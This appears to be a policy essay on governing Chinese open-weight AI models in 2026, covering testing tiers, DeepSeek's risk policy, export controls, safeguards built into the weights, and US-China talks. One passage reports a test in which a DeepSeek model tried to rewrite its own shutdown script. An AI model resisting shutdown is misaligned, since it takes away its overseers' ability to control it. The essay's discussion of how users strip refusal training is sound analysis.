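Testing agreements also need rules for how the results affect release. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter release conditions for models with higher measured risk. Most models would remain freely downloadable, while the weights of the most dangerous might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Even restricted weights can leak, as LLaMA's did when someone posted the weights Meta had given to researchers. Özcan and colleagues' tiers also need common risk thresholds, which didn't exist when they wrote in 2025. Without them, one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

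Chinese legal experts suggested something similar at a roundtable in May 2026. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The experts' plan is only a proposal, but the Chinese government could enforce it.

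On 3 December, DeepSeek published its own risk policy, which requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate model with the strongest model people can already download and with the leading closed models.

This is close to a test of marginal risk, and it has the weakness that Bengio and colleagues warned about. GLM-5.3 is already public, so a new DeepSeek model could match it at hacking and appear to add almost no risk. Comparisons with closed models could also mislead. DeepSeek might decide that a release was harmless because a closed American model could do the same things, but the American company can ban abusive customers, which DeepSeek couldn't do once they had downloaded its weights.

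The policy is still better than none, and outsiders can now ask DeepSeek to explain a release that seems to break it. Its title refers to "systemic risk", a term from the European Union's AI Act, so DeepSeek may have written it partly for European regulators. The Act covers foreign developers that supply models in the EU, and the European Commission can fine them, though it might struggle to collect from a company with no business in Europe.

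| Proposal or rule | Who could enforce it against a Chinese developer | What a dangerous result would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide mandatory testing | The Chinese government | Publication |
| Tests as a condition of entering the US market | US regulators, through hosts and sellers | Lawful sale in the United States |
| NIST standards | Customers, and later federal agencies | Sales to those customers |
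| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Lawful supply in Europe |
| Chinese legal experts' tiers | The Chinese government | Publication, or use abroad |
| DeepSeek's policy | DeepSeek | Publication of DeepSeek's own weights |

### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer might also be able to make a model safe enough to publish. Training it to refuse harmful requests isn't enough, because users can easily remove that training, and the filters around a hosted model aren't released with the weights. ChinaTechNews reports that in a November test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. The test was about loss of control, not misuse, but it shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on software that the developer keeps.

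A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out text related to biological threats when training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their general abilities, and the protection survived retraining on about 300 million tokens of such text, far more than safeguards added after training usually withstand. However, the models could still use this material if it was in the prompt, so an attacker who already had the right documents could recover some of the lost ability.

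The developer can instead confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training and remove that part before publishing. It could still offer the complete model to vetted biologists through its own service. Amodei calls recent work on this method by Anthropic and the company AE Studio promising. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) tested the method earlier on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with ordinary biology standing in for the dangerous kind. Restoring the removed knowledge took about seven times as much retraining as restoring it after a common method of making a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

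Seven times a small cost may still be affordable, so this delays misuse but may not prevent it. Researchers have criticised other unlearning methods, and designs meant to resist tampering, for damaging useful abilities or failing against determined users. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss these approaches. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that capable might work out some of what its developer left out of the training data.

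These methods suit biology much better than cyber. Few customers would notice if a model lacked knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but a model that can repair code can usually find flaws in it too. Zhipu could have left out GLM-5.3's training in finding vulnerabilities, which would probably have made the model worse at hacking. It would also have made the model less useful to defenders, and a well-funded attacker could have added some of that training later.

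### Why Beijing has allowed open release

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights, so it must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open release has served the government well by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, bringing attention to Chinese startups and putting pressure on American laboratories' prices while Washington is trying to hold China back.

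In July, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source". Webster notes that in the same speech Xi also asked for more awareness of risk and better protection against loss of control. Some observers took the speech as a decision to publish whatever the risk, but Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and security and hasn't yet decided how to balance them. On 3 November, an official of the state planning agency also promised both faster AI legislation and safety standards and continued support for open development, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

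### What Chinese rules cover

China's existing release review was not designed to hold back dangerous models, although an August headline in Compliance Week, *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), suggests that China has the legal means to do so. The review, which MacCarthy mentions, applies to models offered to the public in China and checks mainly for forbidden political content. Özcan and colleagues found that the 2023 rules behind it pay little attention to dangerous abilities that emerge in advanced models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a newer state-led test that covers concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Neither the review nor the test seems likely to have caught GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits.

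Chinese export law could do more to restrict foreign access to models. In the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The officials worried about losing valuable technology and about the US government using Anthropic's Mythos against China. Two of Reuters' sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

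The proposal that followed in October covers 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes reports that it would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code, restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities and require companies to register some other exports in advance. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television as saying that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs. The controls would apply when a company transfers the technology itself or deploys it on servers abroad.

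That distinction makes sense for preventing misuse, because the developer keeps control of its online service. The effect depends on whether officials treat a general model that is very good at finding flaws as "technology for discovering vulnerabilities". If they do, they could block the successor to GLM-5.3, but if they mean only specialised tools, little will change. The narrower reading seems more likely so far, because the same account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and the startup MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, although registration is not a safety test.

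Voluntary commitments have done little so far. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Zhipu joined Western companies in promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, and two years later Zhipu published GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay. DeepSeek's new policy refers to red lines drawn up by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which at least gives Chinese companies a common document to work from.

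### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster thinks Beijing is more likely to close its models because of serious cyberattacks than because dissidents can use them. He doubts the common prediction about dissidents because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely enough to trace anyone who tries to mobilise large numbers of people.

China has many potential targets for cyberattacks. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what appeared to be records on a billion Chinese residents, taken from a Shanghai police database that had been left open to the internet. In 2023 ransomware disabled the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted trading in US government bonds. In 2025 the Chinese government accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

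Of these cases, attacks by criminals give Beijing a stronger reason to restrict open models than attacks by foreign states do. The National Security Agency has access to better tools than GLM-5.3, so withholding Chinese weights would hardly protect China from it. Webster adds that China was already very vulnerable to foreign states before language models existed. But a Chinese hospital with an old server is as vulnerable as a Korean bank to a criminal's agent running on DeepSeek, and a gang abroad has little to fear from the Chinese police. A series of such attacks could persuade officials that open release was hurting China itself.

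An attack outside China might also lead China to close its open models, if the world blamed one of them. Webster compares such blame to the accusations China faced over COVID-19. A demonstration that a model could help someone make a pathogen might alarm Chinese leaders too, though they could respond by requiring safeguards instead of closing the models.

Some Chinese experts have told Webster that because the United States is ahead, it will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, giving Beijing time to block the next open release. This is reasonable, but Beijing had such a warning from Mythos in April, and Zhipu still published GLM-5.3 at the end of August. If officials wait for an actual disaster, they can still block the next model, but they can't recall the ones already in circulation.

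### Paris, the United Nations and the US-China talks

In Paris on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. The governments included France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

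The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing advanced models and to publish results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive details. On open weights, the developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards and the importance of addressing it. They also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes any copy that someone has downloaded. The text sets no deadlines and no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. A standard format for results would still be useful, especially after the confusion over how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models.

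Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a non-binding appeal for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

The contacts between Washington and Beijing matter more, because they include the government that can stop a Chinese release. In September the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had defined which incidents would count. By 17 November neither government had said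 publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he instead emphasised an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions agreement on minimum guardrails but gives no details. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to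 EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

None of this obliges a Chinese company to test a model or withhold one, but the incident channel could still help modestly. If American or British testers found something alarming after a company announced a model but before it released the weights, they could tell Beijing privately and ask for a delay. Chinese officials might ignore the request, but they could not claim that nobody had warned them.

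### Restrictions as a bargaining tool

Some American officials might hope to use restrictions to get an agreement, but the events of November are ambiguous evidence on whether this works. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still reached some understanding on AI, so restrictions don't make talks impossible. They may not have helped either, because the two governments had already agreed to the dialogue in September. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test a fragile détente.

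Threatening to ban business use would put little pressure on Chinese developers, because they would lose little immediate revenue from companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, which have never paid them. Computing power matters far more to them, but trading chips for a promise not to publish model weights would be dangerous. The developers would use the chips to train stronger models, and Beijing could keep those models for its army and security services, which is the outcome Anthropic fears most. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, so offering to sell more of them might not achieve much anyway.

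The American side would also have to ask for an agreement, and a president who opposes global rules on AI is unlikely to use his bargaining power to get one. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but AsiaOne reported that tariff cuts and the fate of a tariff truce appeared to be on the agenda.

Conditional access to the American market looks more promising than a threat. If American companies could host any model that had passed a test before publication, Moonshot would have a commercial reason to submit Kimi K4, and Beijing wouldn't have to make a public concession. This works only if Chinese models can pass, because if the United States banned them whatever the result, their developers would gain nothing from testing and might as well publish at once.

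Biology may be the easiest subject for a first agreement. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because a pandemic would hurt China too. The two governments could agree that their companies will test whether open models help with dangerous pathogens, and leave the most dangerous material out of training, without also having to agree on chips or distillation. Each could check part of the other's compliance without inspectors, since anyone can download a published model and repeat the test. They would discover a violation only after the weights were public, but a developer that expected to be caught would have a reason to test properly before release.
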